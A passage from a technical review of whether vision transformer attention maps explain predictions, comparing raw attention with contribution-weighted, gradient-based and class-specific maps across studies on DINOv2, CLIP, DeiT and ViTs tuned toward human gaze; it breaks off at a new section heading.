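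A similarity can be near zero because the patch part is very small next to an unrelated register part, or because the register part cancels the patch part. For example, if the patches add (1, 0) and the registers add (-1, 10), the total is (0, 10), which is at right angles to the patch part even though the patches contributed. In both cases, the map does not show where the output came from.

The giant model's registers also show how a nearly constant token can still pass on information about the individual photograph. In the second-to-last layer, the register with the largest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between photographs. But a few huge numbers determine that similarity, and the layer normalisation before attention shrinks them, so smaller numbers that vary between photographs can influence the keys and values.

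In the models without registers, Lappe and Giese compared the length of what the patches add to the class token in the last layer with the length of the token's earlier state. In the giant model, the earlier state was much longer. They also compared the class token at every layer with its final version. In the three smaller models, the similarity jumped at the last layer, so that layer still changes the token a lot. In the giant model, the similarity rose gradually and the token was almost finished one layer before the end, so the last map describes a small correction.

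The giant model without registers has high-norm tokens among its patches, so even the part of its output that comes from patches is not purely local. Ordinary patches may contribute even less.

Lappe and Giese suggest that the largest models have more capacity than their training task requires, which lets them assemble the summary of the picture before the last layer. Depth alone might also explain part of the result. The giant model has 40 layers, so together they can produce the same total change in the class token as a 12-layer model even if each layer changes it less. Comparing four sizes of one model family can't separate the two explanations.

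For the small and base models, the findings support using the last map to see where the last attention step reads from, but they don't show that each patch token represents only its own patch. If the patch tokens on a dog's back have absorbed features of its head, the output from patches alone will match the full output perfectly, and the map will still highlight the back.

### Can a network do without the hidden routes?

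Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers. A class token that is added only at the end has no earlier state to carry forward. The network might then store information about the whole image in spare patches again. To prevent this, they favour training methods that keep each patch token similar to its neighbours. Earlier work removed high-norm tokens this way by fine-tuning on a small dataset.

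Nobody has established how much removing the hidden routes would hurt classification. Lappe and Giese call for a comparison between models of equal complexity, with and without these routes, because relying on a few summary tokens may be part of why large models classify well. So far, designers have added such routes rather than removing them.

Peruzzo, Sangineto and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers*, had already removed one of these routes in a small ViT by deleting the residual connection around the last layer's attention step for all tokens. The class token's earlier state can then reach the classifier only if the class token attends to itself or to tokens that contain the same information.

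They also added a training objective that rewards compact attention maps. For each head in the last layer, they took the class token's scores before the softmax, kept those above the average, and grouped neighbouring patches into connected regions. If region $i$ holds a share $P_i$ of the remaining total, the spatial entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

One region gives 0, two equal regions give 0.69, and ten equal specks give 2.3. Peruzzo and colleagues applied the objective before the softmax because training otherwise led to a trivial solution, with all the attention on a single patch.

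They tested each change on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary small ViT | 74.22% |
| No residual connection around the last attention step | 74.64% |
| Also no layer normalisation before the last feed-forward step | 75.72% |
| Also no residual connection around the last feed-forward step | 73.76% |
| Ordinary ViT with the entropy objective | 74.78% |
| Entropy objective, without the last attention step's residual connection and the normalisation after it | 76.72% |

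Removing the residual connection around the last attention step did not hurt accuracy here, which is encouraging for Lappe and Giese's advice. But their advice goes much further than removing one connection, and they did not find the problem in the small model. In a giant model, whose last layer makes only a small correction, removing this connection would force a much larger change in how the network works.

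The full method also improved the outlines, raising the best head's IoU under the 60% rule from 19.2 to 31.2 on PASCAL VOC 2012. The objective directly rewards maps with a few large regions, so this gain can't be attributed to the missing residual connection. Peruzzo and colleagues did not test whether the new maps identify the patches on which the prediction depends. The class token can still attend to itself in the last layer, so information it took from a region in layer 5 can reach the classifier without that region appearing in the map.

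## Does a large attention weight mean a large contribution?

A patch can receive most of the class token's attention and still contribute very little to the token. The attention weight only scales the patch's value vector, and the contribution also depends on that vector's length and direction. So even when nearly all of the last layer's output comes from patches, as in the smaller DINOv2 models, the attention map can rank those patches wrongly.

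### What a patch adds to the class token

Each head multiplies the value vector $v_j$ of patch $j$ by its part of the output matrix, $W_O$, to get the transformed value $\tilde v_j = W_O v_j$. The patch's contribution is its attention weight times this vector, $a_j \tilde v_j$. The attention step adds the sum of these contributions over all tokens and heads to the class token, plus a constant that is the same for every image.

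Suppose a photograph shows a dog in the snow, and one head gives a patch on the dog's back a weight of 0.6 and a patch of snow a weight of 0.1. The transformed value has length 0.2 for the dog's back and 5 for the snow, so the dog's back adds a vector of length 0.12 and the snow adds one of length 0.5.

Length alone doesn't show which label a contribution supports. A linear classifier has one learned vector per class, and the class's score is the dot product of that vector with the final class token. If we ignore the steps after attention, projecting a contribution on a class vector shows how much it raises or lowers that class's score. In this example, the class vectors for "dog" and "wolf" are (1, 0) and (0, 1):

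| Patch | Attention weight | Transformed value | Contribution | Effect on "dog" | Effect on "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's back | 0.6 | (0.2, 0) | (0.12, 0) | +0.12 | 0 |
| Snow | 0.1 | (-3, 4) | (-0.3, 0.4) | -0.3 | +0.4 |

An attention map can highlight a dog while snow in the same image pushes the prediction towards "wolf". Attention weights can't show this effect, because they are never negative and aren't specific to any class.

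Researchers first studied this problem in text models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone. In BERT, the marker that separates sentences gets a lot of attention but adds little, because its vectors are short. For most tokens, vector lengths vary less, typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average, so the correction matters most for a few unusual tokens. Some work on image transformers has adopted this measure. For example, *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) uses it instead of raw attention to draw its maps.

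Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, added direction. If $o$ is the total output of the attention step, the share of token $j$ is

$$c_j = a_j \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, \tilde v_j)$$

The shares add up to 100%, but individual shares can be negative. If the two patches in the example were the only tokens, the snow's share would be 111% and the share of the dog's back would be -11%.

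In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained only 5.5% of the variation in these shares. Much of the mismatch came from the first token, which receives a lot of attention but contributes little. Without that token, the weight explained 44.9%. Adding length raised this to 57.9%, while adding direction instead raised it to 83.4%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested only language models, although the formula applies to any attention layer. Image transformers also have attention sinks, so a similar mismatch is likely there. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* reports that replacing CLIP's sink tokens with nearby ordinary ones in the final layers slightly improved its matching of pictures with captions, which suggests that what sinks add can do some harm.

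### Which patches could raise the class score?

The classifier's class vectors can also be applied before the end of the network. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, projected every token on them after every layer, in seven ViTs. This works because all these vectors have the same number of entries, though training only ever applies the classifier to its normal input at the end. They then ranked the classes by score and recorded the position of the correct one:

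$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{number of classes ranked above the correct one}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

Only a score of exactly 1 means that the token ranks the correct class first. With 1,000 classes, a token that ranks the correct class eleventh still scores 0.99.

The average score rose with depth for both the class token and the patch tokens. Patches on the object developed class information in earlier layers than background patches, but both had high scores in the deeper layers. After the last layer of a ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 60.7% of patch tokens. It ranked first for at least one patch token in 95.6% of the pictures, while the network classified only 81.7% correctly, so some misclassified pictures still contained a token with the right answer. However, one correct token is a lenient criterion because each picture has 49 patch tokens.

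Vilas and colleagues then changed what the patches could exchange:

| Change to ViT-B/32 | Patches measured | Correct class ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 60.73% |
| No attention between different patches | All | 0.12% |
| None | On the object | 71.91% |
| Background patches removed | On the object | 44.70% |
| None | In the background | 56.24% |
| Object patches removed | In the background | 38.68% |

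Without attention between patches, the result fell to about chance for 1,000 classes. Preventing the patches from attending to the class token made no difference. Patch tokens therefore get their class information from each other. The classifier also seems to have learned the typical surroundings of its classes, since background patches often indicated the right class after the object was gone (last row). Some of these patches may still have contained a bit of the object, because 32-pixel patches are large.

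To find the patches that would help the class token most, Vilas and colleagues used a gradient. They projected the class token on the class vectors after a given layer, computed the loss for a chosen class, and calculated how quickly the loss would fall if the class token attended more to each patch. If we leave out normalisation and the feed-forward step, the same calculation for a class score $s_c$ with class vector $e_c$ gives

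$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_j} = e_c \cdot \tilde v_j$$

The gradient of the class score with respect to a patch's attention weight is the patch's contribution to the score before multiplying by that weight. For "dog", it is 0.2 for the dog's back and -3 for the snow. A patch can have a high gradient and a weight near zero, in which case the class token receives little of the patch's useful information. However, the gradient describes a hypothetical change in which one weight rises alone, whereas the softmax would lower the others.

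Vilas and colleagues suggest comparing these values with the class token's attention weights to find useful patches that receive little attention. They show example maps, including one for an impala that the network misclassified as an ibex, but do not report how often the most useful patches are also the most attended.

Vilas and colleagues summed the gradients over layers and heads, then tested the resulting ranking by removing patches. Accuracy held up, and sometimes improved, when they removed up to 60% of the patches, starting with the lowest-ranked. Averaged over the whole removal process, accuracy was 83.6% when the lowest-ranked patches were removed first and 41.3% when the highest-ranked were. An established method from 2021 did slightly better on both tests (84.5% and 39.3%). Both methods' rankings clearly beat a random order, but Vilas and colleagues did not compare them with raw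 attention.

They also trained separate linear classifiers to read the class from each token. These classifiers sometimes decoded the class better than the network's own class vectors did, but their scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the network's decision. A patch can contain information about the class in a form that the network's classifier doesn't use.

### Correcting attention for length and direction

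Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, built a corrected map that covers all layers. Their method, TokenTM, multiplies the attention paid to token $j$ by

$$w_j = \frac{\lVert \tilde x_j \rVert}{\lVert x_j \rVert} \cdot \frac{\exp(\cos(x_j, \tilde x_j))}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(x_k, \tilde x_k))}$$

where $x_j$ is the token's vector before the layer transforms it and $\tilde x_j$ is the vector afterwards. The first factor is large if the transformation makes the vector longer, and the second if it keeps the vector's direction. TokenTM also weights attention by the gradient of the chosen class's probability and sets negative gradients to zero. It treats the feed-forward step as a layer in which each token attends only to itself, and multiplies the tables of all layers as rollout does.

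Wu and colleagues compared it with other methods on DeiT. They measured IoU on ImageNet pictures with outlined objects and ran the removal tests on ordinary ImageNet pictures. GAE, an earlier method, uses the gradients and combines the layers without correcting for length or direction.

| Map | Average IoU | Accuracy, lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) | Accuracy, highest-ranked removed first (lower is better) |
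|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 36.4 | 48.7 | 25.4 |
| Rollout | 39.4 | 43.2 | 32.3 |
| GAE | 61.6 | 57.5 | 15.9 |
| TokenTM | 64.2 | 58.1 | 15.8 |

TokenTM and GAE both do far better than raw attention, which suggests that TokenTM's corrections for length and direction add little. An experiment on ViT-Base supports this. Combining the layers raised IoU from 33.4 to 58.3, correcting for length raised it to 59.6, and adding direction raised it to 60.3. In the removal tests, the two corrections together changed accuracy by less than a point, so they improved the outline more than faithfulness.

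Length and direction may still matter, because TokenTM measures direction only indirectly. It compares a token with its own transformed version rather than with a class vector. A transformation could turn a patch's vector sharply towards "wolf", making the patch important to that label, but TokenTM would reduce the patch's weight because the direction changed. The method also discards negative gradients, so its map can't show that the snow counts against "dog".

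### Reading contributions as text in CLIP

CLIP makes contributions easier to interpret because it places pictures and texts in the same space. To classify a picture, it applies another learned projection $P$ to the final class token and compares the result with the vectors of texts such as "An image of a dog". These text vectors act as class vectors, so a class can be anything that words can describe.

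Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to split CLIP's picture vector into parts. The contribution of token $i$ through head $h$ of layer $l$ is

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\, a_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1})$$

where $W_{VO}$ combines the value and output matrices and $z_i^{l-1}$ is the token entering the layer. Summing over layers and heads gives one vector per patch, and its dot product with a text vector shows how much that patch contributes to the match.

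Masks made from the contribution scores had an average IoU of 54.5 on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, compared with 43.8 for raw attention and 40.6 for rollout. Part of the advantage may come from the text, because the contribution map uses the name of the class to look for and the raw attention map does not.

The strongest evidence that these contributions affect predictions comes from changing them. Gandelsman and colleagues used text descriptions to find heads that respond to places, then replaced each head's direct contribution to the picture vector with its average over many pictures. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds. In the Large model, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, while changing ten random heads gave at most 57.7% in five attempts.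 In the Huge model, the gain was much smaller, from 37.2% to 43.3%. The experiment supports dividing the contributions among heads, but it did not test whether the patch scores within a head rank regions correctly.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, used the patch contributions to label regions. They first tested on COCO whether a patch's contribution in a single layer matches the name of the object there. In one test, they averaged the vectors inside an object's box and picked the closest category name. In another, they checked whether the patch that best matched an object's name lay inside its box. They also labelled every patch of the pictures in five segmentation datasets. The results for CLIP ViT-B/16 were:

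| Vector compared with the text | Correct category for the box | Best patch inside the box | Segmentation (average IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch token | 11.3% | 19.9% | 11.9 |
| Value in the last layer | 8.4% | 21.8% | 26.3 |
| Contribution, third-to-last layer | 25.5% | 60.9% | 16.5 |
| Contribution, second-to-last layer | 37.0% | 62.7% | 20.4 |
| Contribution, last layer | 43.1% | 65.7% | 25.6 |

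The contributions match the text much better than the final patch tokens do, which is plausible because CLIP's training compares only the class token with text. Most of the patch tokens' match disappears at the residual connection, where the network adds the patches' earlier state to the output of the last attention step. The output alone identified the category in 35.7% of boxes, while the sum identified it in only 15.1%.

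Multiplying the values by the class token's attention greatly improves the results of both box tests, but the values alone do slightly better at segmentation. The attention weights therefore help to pick out patches that match an object's name, but they may not be needed for labelling every patch. The tests may have processed the values differently, so the comparison between columns is uncertain.

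The full TraceCLIP method uses contributions only as a guide:

1. Give each patch the category that best matches its last-layer contribution, along with a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Set the cost of moving between neighbouring patches to 1 if their labels agree. If they differ, add the lower of the two confidences. A step from a "dog" patch with confidence 0.9 to a "grass" patch with confidence 0.6 costs 1.6.
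3. Find the cheapest path between every pair of patches, and give pairs with short paths more weight.
4. Combine these weights with the similarity of the patches' queries, and use the result to average the last-layer values.
5. Compare the averaged vectors with the category names to get the final labels.

Averaging by query similarity alone scored 37.5, and the full method scored 39.8. The best earlier method without extra training scored 38.2. On three datasets that include a background category, TraceCLIP scored 42.7 and the best earlier method scored 41.4. For the Large model, the gains were 4.5 and 2.9 points. Most of the improvement over direct reading comes from averaging similar patches, and contributions add about 2 points. These scores measure how well each method locates and names objects. Liu and colleagues did not test whether removing patches changed CLIP's own match with a text.

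### What a contribution map leaves out

A contribution map accounts for what attention adds to the class token, but the feed-forward steps also change the token. Their direct effect on CLIP's output is small. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct output of all feed-forward steps with its average, accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points. Chatzoudis and colleagues found a larger drop on ImageNet-100, but they removed a contribution entirely, while an average keeps the part that is the same for every picture, so the two results may be compatible. Feed-forward steps in earlier layers can also affect the output indirectly, by changing the input to later attention steps.

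There is no unique way to divide a feed-forward step's output among the patches. Suppose a neuron in that step responds only when the class token contains evidence of both fur and a snout, and one patch supplied the evidence of fur while another supplied the evidence of a snout. Neither patch would have activated the neuron alone. A map could credit either patch or split the credit between them, and the addition that makes attention contributions exact doesn't determine which choice is correct.

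The final layer normalisation also complicates the sum, because it divides the class token by the spread of its numbers, which depends on every contribution. Gandelsman and colleagues keep this divisor fixed at the value measured for the picture and share the constant part equally among the contributions. The contributions then add up correctly, but they don't predict how the prediction would change if a patch were removed. A patch that adds a long vector unrelated to any class can still increase the spread, which shrinks all class scores and makes the prediction less confident.

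Like a raw attention map, a contribution map ignores the mixing between patches in earlier layers, which is the most serious omission for a heat map. In Vilas and colleagues' ViT-B/32, patch tokens could hardly identify the class without that mixing. If the snow patch contributes strongly to "wolf", the map can't show whether the classifier has learned to associate wolves with snow or the snow patch's token has absorbed features of the animal's face.

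## Does the map change when the prediction changes?

For a photograph of a cat next to a dog, the class token map is the same whether the classifier predicts "cat" or "dog". The network computes its attention weights before it applies the classifier, so the map can't depend on which class gets the highest score. Some methods therefore add class information to the map, and some networks have a separate class token for each class. Conversely, further training can change the map but leave the predictions almost the same.

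### The order of computation

A linear classifier's score for class $c$ is $s_c = w_c \cdot z$, the dot product of the class vector and the final class token. Suppose the final class token for the photograph is (2, 1), and two teams train different classifiers on the same frozen network:

| Classifier | "Cat" vector | "Dog" vector | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | Cat |
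| Second | (0.2, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 2 | Dog |

The classifiers disagree but share one map, so the map can't explain their disagreement or why the first classifier prefers "cat" to "dog". Attention rollout has the same limitation. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, left both kinds of map out of a test that compares maps for different classes, because each gives the same map for an image whichever class is chosen.

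The bright patches may still be relevant. Both classifiers might depend on features from the cat and the dog, and a map that highlights both animals would then correctly show where those features came from, but not how each classifier weighs them.

### Networks trained together with their classifier

Most supervised ViTs are trained together with their classifier. The training error passes back through the classifier to the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so the network may learn to attend to whatever helps the classifier. Since a larger attention weight on a patch that supports a class raises that class's score, training tends to raise the weights on patches that support the correct label.

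This reply to the argument from the order of computation is reasonable but limited, because the trained network still produces only one map per photograph. The map might highlight the regions that matter to the task as a whole, but it can't separate the evidence for one class from the evidence for another.

Brocki and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO network on 854 cropped lung scans, each showing a nodule, to tell benign nodules from malignant ones. It reached 85% accuracy on the test scans. The attention maps almost always highlighted the nodule, whether it was benign or malignant. We would expect this if both diagnoses depend on the nodule, but a doctor would want to know which of its features suggested cancer. The maps also aren't good evidence that the network learned where to attend from the diagnoses, because DINO's maps tend to follow the main object before any fine-tuning.

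A better test would fine-tune two copies of one network on the same photographs with different labels. The photographs could show animals in varied landscapes, and one copy would learn to classify the animal while the other learned to classify the landscape. If attention adapts to what the network is trained to predict, the first copy's maps should shift towards the animals and the second copy's towards the landscapes. The animals and landscapes would have to be paired at random, or the second copy could identify a desert by the camel in it. A third copy, trained on shuffled labels, would show how much the maps change through further training alone.

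### Adding the class with gradients

Chefer and colleagues keep the multiplication of layers from rollout but replace the attention weights with scores for a chosen class. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the chosen class a relevance of 1 and all other classes 0.
2. Pass this relevance back through the network. Each number shares its relevance among the inputs that produced it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If three inputs contributed 3, 1 and -2, they get three quarters, one quarter and nothing.
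3. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight, and multiply it by the relevance that reached the weight.
4. Set negative products to zero, average over the heads, and combine the layers as in rollout.

In formulas, with $\nabla A_l$ for the gradients in layer $l$, $R_l$ for the relevance, $\mathbb{E}_h$ for the average over heads and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry,

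$$\bar A_l = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left(\nabla A_l \odot R_l\right)^+, \qquad C = \bar A_L\,\bar A_{L-1}\cdots \bar A_1$$

The map is the class token's row of $C$. An attention weight on a dog patch may have a positive gradient for "dog" and a negative one for "cat". It then adds to the dog map and is left out of the cat map. Like TokenTM, the method can't show that a patch counts against a class.

The residual connections need special treatment because dividing relevance in proportion to each source's contribution can produce large values that grow from layer to layer. Suppose a number in a token's vector is 1 because the residual connection supplied 101 and the attention step added -100. The two sources would then get shares of 101 and -100. Chefer and colleagues rescale the totals, which in this example gives each source about half.

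They show photographs that contain two objects of different classes. Their method produces a different map for each class, while every other method they tried, except Grad-CAM, produces nearly the same map for both. They selected these examples and did not score them. Their numerical comparison uses ordinary ImageNet photographs, where mapping the true class instead of the predicted one improves the removal scores by about one point. We could expect only a small gain, because the two maps are identical whenever the network is right.

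The method also outlines objects better than raw attention. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, raw attention from the last layer had an average IoU of 46.4. Chefer and colleagues' scores reached 59.9 with the last layer alone and 62.0 with all layers. Most of the gain therefore comes from the relevance and the gradients rather than the earlier layers.

Brocki and colleagues use gradients in a simpler way. Their class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM) look only at the patch tokens that enter the last attention layer, after layer normalisation. If $T_{ij}$ is number $j$ in the vector of patch $i$, the patch's score for class $c$ is

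$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

For a patch token (2, -1) with gradients of 0.3 and 0.5, the score is 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1. This is the patch's exact contribution if the class score depends linearly on the token, and an approximation otherwise. Scores can be negative, so the map can show evidence against a class.

Working out the gradient shows how CDAM relates to the ordinary map. For one head, and leaving out bias terms,

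$$S_{i,c} = a_i\left[\,g_c\cdot v_i + \frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{64}}\; g_c\cdot(v_i - o)\right]$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight, $o$ is the head's output and $g_c$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that output. The first term is the effect of the patch's value. The second is the effect of its key, which changes how the head divides its attention. Both terms are multiplied by $a_i$, which explains why Brocki and colleagues found that patches with no attention had no score either. A CDAM map can dim a bright patch or turn it negative, but it can't recover an object that the class token read in an earlier layer and ignored in the last one. Brocki and colleagues accordingly present it as an explanation of the classifier and the last layer, and not of the whole network.

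The same calculation works without a classifier. Brocki and colleagues averaged the class tokens of 30 example pictures and replaced the class score with the dot product between this average and the class token of a new picture. For a photograph of an elephant, the "zebra" map highlighted part of the trunk, presumably because the network represents the trunk's wrinkles much like stripes. A class token map could not have revealed that resemblance, because it cannot be computed for a chosen class such as "zebra".

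### A test with two labelled objects

Brocki and colleagues measured how well maps separate classes on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with more than one labelled object. They excluded pictures whose labels were two names for the same thing, such as "notebook" and "laptop". For each picture, they made one map for the class of interest and another for the other object. They then blurred regions in the order given by each map and recorded the score of the class of interest. If a method separates the classes, the map for the class of interest should predict the changes in that score much better than the map for the other object.

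In a second test, they blurred random squares and checked whether the total map value inside a square matched the change in the score. The table shows how much better the right map did than the wrong one. The columns use different scales.

| Map | Blurring in order | Blurring random squares |
|---|---|---|
| Class token attention | 0 | -0.2 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 3 | 0.0 |
| Relevance propagation with gradients | 293 | 6.6 |
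| Grad-CAM | 681 | 9.4 |
| CDAM | 739 | 14.6 |
| CDAM, averaged over 50 noisy copies of the tokens | 823 | 13.4 |

The zero for class token attention follows from its definition, which gives both classes the same map. More surprisingly, partial relevance propagation produces nearly the same map for different classes, even though it starts from the chosen class. A method that includes the class in its formula may therefore still not produce a class-specific map.

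The third row is a version of Chefer and colleagues' method that multiplies the gradients by the attention weights instead of the relevance. It separates the classes somewhat, but much less than CDAM or Grad-CAM. This may be because it follows the signal through all layers, where information about the two objects has mixed, while CDAM and Grad-CAM use only the last one. The test used a linear classifier on a frozen DINO network, and Brocki and colleagues were testing their own method, so the exact ranking may not hold for other ViTs.

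The values in CDAM's map for the wrong class ran opposite to the actual changes in the score. Evidence for one object often counted against the other, which a map without negative values can't show.

### One class token for each class

Another solution is to build a network whose attention maps are class-specific from the start. Xu, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-class Token Transformer for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, gave a small ViT as many class tokens as there are classes. They argue that a single class token inevitably mixes information from different objects and the background. In their network, MCTformer, the score of class $c$ is simply the average of the $D$ numbers in its own token:

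$$s_c = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} T_{c,j}$$

The training labels list the classes in each picture but not their positions. The "cat" score comes only from the "cat" token, so training pushes that token to collect evidence of cats. Its attention weights on the patches then form a map of where the cat is. Xu and colleagues average these weights over the last three layers, which gave the best outlines.

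On the PASCAL VOC training photographs, the maps had an average IoU of 47.2. This score covers 20 object classes and the background, so a perfect outline of a dog labeled "cat" counts as an error. The score rose to 55.2 when each patch's value also drew on the patches it attends to, and to 61.7 when Xu and colleagues also combined the maps with those of a second classifier that reads the patch tokens. When a learned linear layer, rather than the simple average, computed the class scores, the attention maps scored only 41.5.

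MCTformer supports the reply about joint training, because it shows that labels alone can teach a class token to attend to a particular class of object. However, its class tokens can also attend to each other, so the "cat" token may take some of its evidence from the "dog" token. The cat map leaves out the "cat" token's attention to the "dog" token.

Hanna and Borth (2025), in *Know Your Attention Maps*, found that a network with a separate token for each class can still use one class's token to recognise another class. Their network also has one class token per class, plus a register token. At each training step, they randomly chose about half of the tokens for classes not in the image and set their outputs to zero, which should discourage the network from using a token for the wrong class. They also removed about two thirds of the attention heads.

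In Hanna and Borth's examples, the maps made without random masking often had accurate shapes but the wrong classes, especially for buildings, sky and walls. For instance, the map from the "building" token could sharply outline the sky. Random masking raised the IoU from 71.6 to 72.7 on PASCAL VOC and from 41.9 to 43.2 on COCO. Hanna and Borth describe these as scores for segmentation masks made from the attention maps, but 72.7 and 43.2 match the scores of a second network they trained on those masks, so it is unclear how much the maps improved.

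Neither study gives a separate score for pictures with two labelled objects. The closest evidence is from ADE20K, a collection of complex scenes with 150 object categories. Hanna and Borth's method scored 38.2 on it and MCTformer scored 33.3, so both still make many errors in crowded pictures. Where two maps overlap, Hanna and Borth assign the overlap to the more probable class, which can hide when the maps fail to separate the objects.

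All these scores measure localization, not faithfulness, and apply only to networks built this way. To explain an existing ViT with a single class token, researchers need gradients or signed contributions.

### The dispute over attention in text models

Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 about attention maps that change while predictions stay the same. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent text networks with one attention layer. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance, gradients and the change in the output after removing a word. They found no consistent correlation, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

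Jain and Wallace then kept the text the same and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights in one experiment, and in another they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within a small tolerance. Many very different sets of weights gave nearly the same output. They argued that it is hard to see the original weights as a meaningful explanation if such different ones would have worked equally well.

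Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treats each weight as independent. In a real network, the same learned parameters compute the weights for every text, so the network might never produce the alternative weights. They therefore trained complete networks to give similar outputs with different attention. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation. For example, one classifier may recognise a car by its wheels and another by its headlights. Their maps would differ even though their labels agree, and both maps could be accurate.

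The results depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained such alternative networks for text classification, but the method failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Presumably attention can vary less in those tasks because the answer depends on a few specific words.

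According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), neither side of the dispute has definitive theoretical support, and both rely mainly on experiments. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation in transformers are incorrect, and they propose a way to isolate the components of an attention matrix that affect the output. They report that these components are necessary and sufficient for predicting what the model does in language tasks that require context.

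### What carries over to images

The possibility of alternative weights carries over, and for a single head we can prove it. Changing the class token's weights by amounts $n_j$ leaves the head's output the same if

$$\sum_j n_j v_j = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j n_j = 0$$

The second condition keeps the total weight at 1. In ViT-B/16 each value has 64 numbers, so the two conditions give 65 equations for 197 weights. The weights can therefore change in at least 132 independent directions without affecting the output. Softmax weights are always above zero, so small steps in any of these directions give valid weights.

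In some cases, larger changes to the weights can also leave the output the same. Suppose three patches have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The first map highlights the first two patches, and the second map highlights only the third.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here. The calculation shows that other attention weights would have given the same output, but it doesn't show that the network could compute them for this photograph while keeping the values the same.

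Such experiments mean something different in a ViT because it has several attention layers. In Jain and Wallace's networks, the only attention layer came just before the output. A ViT's class token also carries information from earlier layers, so the prediction may stay the same even if the last layer's attention weights are completely shuffled. That would be evidence against using the last map as an explanation, but it would not show that attention in the earlier layers was unimportant.

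When Jiang and colleagues added an extra token to CLIP, the model itself computed maps without the bright spots, but its accuracy barely changed.

### A ViT trained to attend more like people

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, changed a ViT's attention through training. The study used a ViT-B/16 and the SALICON dataset, which records where people look in photographs, using mouse data as a substitute for eye tracking. Only the parameters of the attention layers could change. The training objective had two parts:

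$$L = \lVert z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}} \rVert^2_{\text{mean}} + \mathrm{KL}(\text{rollout map},\ \text{human map})$$

The first part is the average squared difference between the final class tokens of the new and the original network. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new network's attention rollout map is from the human map. The new network therefore learned to match human attention while keeping its final class token as it was.

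Tuning moved the maps closer to the human ones in all 5,000 test photographs. The original network attended slightly more to large objects, while the tuned network attended more to small ones, as people do. But the changes were modest. Human attention is more concentrated than the network's, and tuning closed only about a tenth of that gap by Knights's measure of concentration.

Accuracy was practically the same before and after tuning. Knights reports this with Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit "no difference" and "some difference". The factors were 222 to 1 in favour of no difference on ImageNet, 243 to 1 on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures, and 89 to 1 on ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds.

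The study answers part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection, because one set of learned parameters produced the new maps for all photographs. But the stable accuracy is less surprising than it sounds, because the frozen classifier uses only the final class token, and training rewarded the network for keeping that token the same. The network could also adjust its value and output matrices, changing what the patches contribute to compensate for the new attention weights. Rollout ignores the values, so it would not show such a change.

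These results don't establish the claim in Knights that human-like attention makes the network easier to interpret. If a map looks more human while the classifier receives almost the same vector, people may trust the map more without learning more about the decision. Or the network may now take more of its evidence from where people look. The study doesn't distinguish between these possibilities because it didn't test whether the newly highlighted regions affect the label.

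An equivalent procedure failed on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its maps became less like human attention, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights takes this as a sign that a ViT's attention is easier to separate from its knowledge of objects. But the ResNet experiment also used a different kind of map, Grad-CAM, which is computed from the network's features and class scores, so changing the map without disturbing the classifier was probably harder.

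The two classifiers on one frozen network share an attention map, which proves that a map doesn't determine the label. The tuned ViT in the gaze experiment shows that similar class tokens can come with different maps. Neither result proves that a particular network doesn't use the patches it attends to. Both classifiers may depend on those patches, and the original and tuned ViTs may recognise the same object from different parts of it.

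### Small changes to the image

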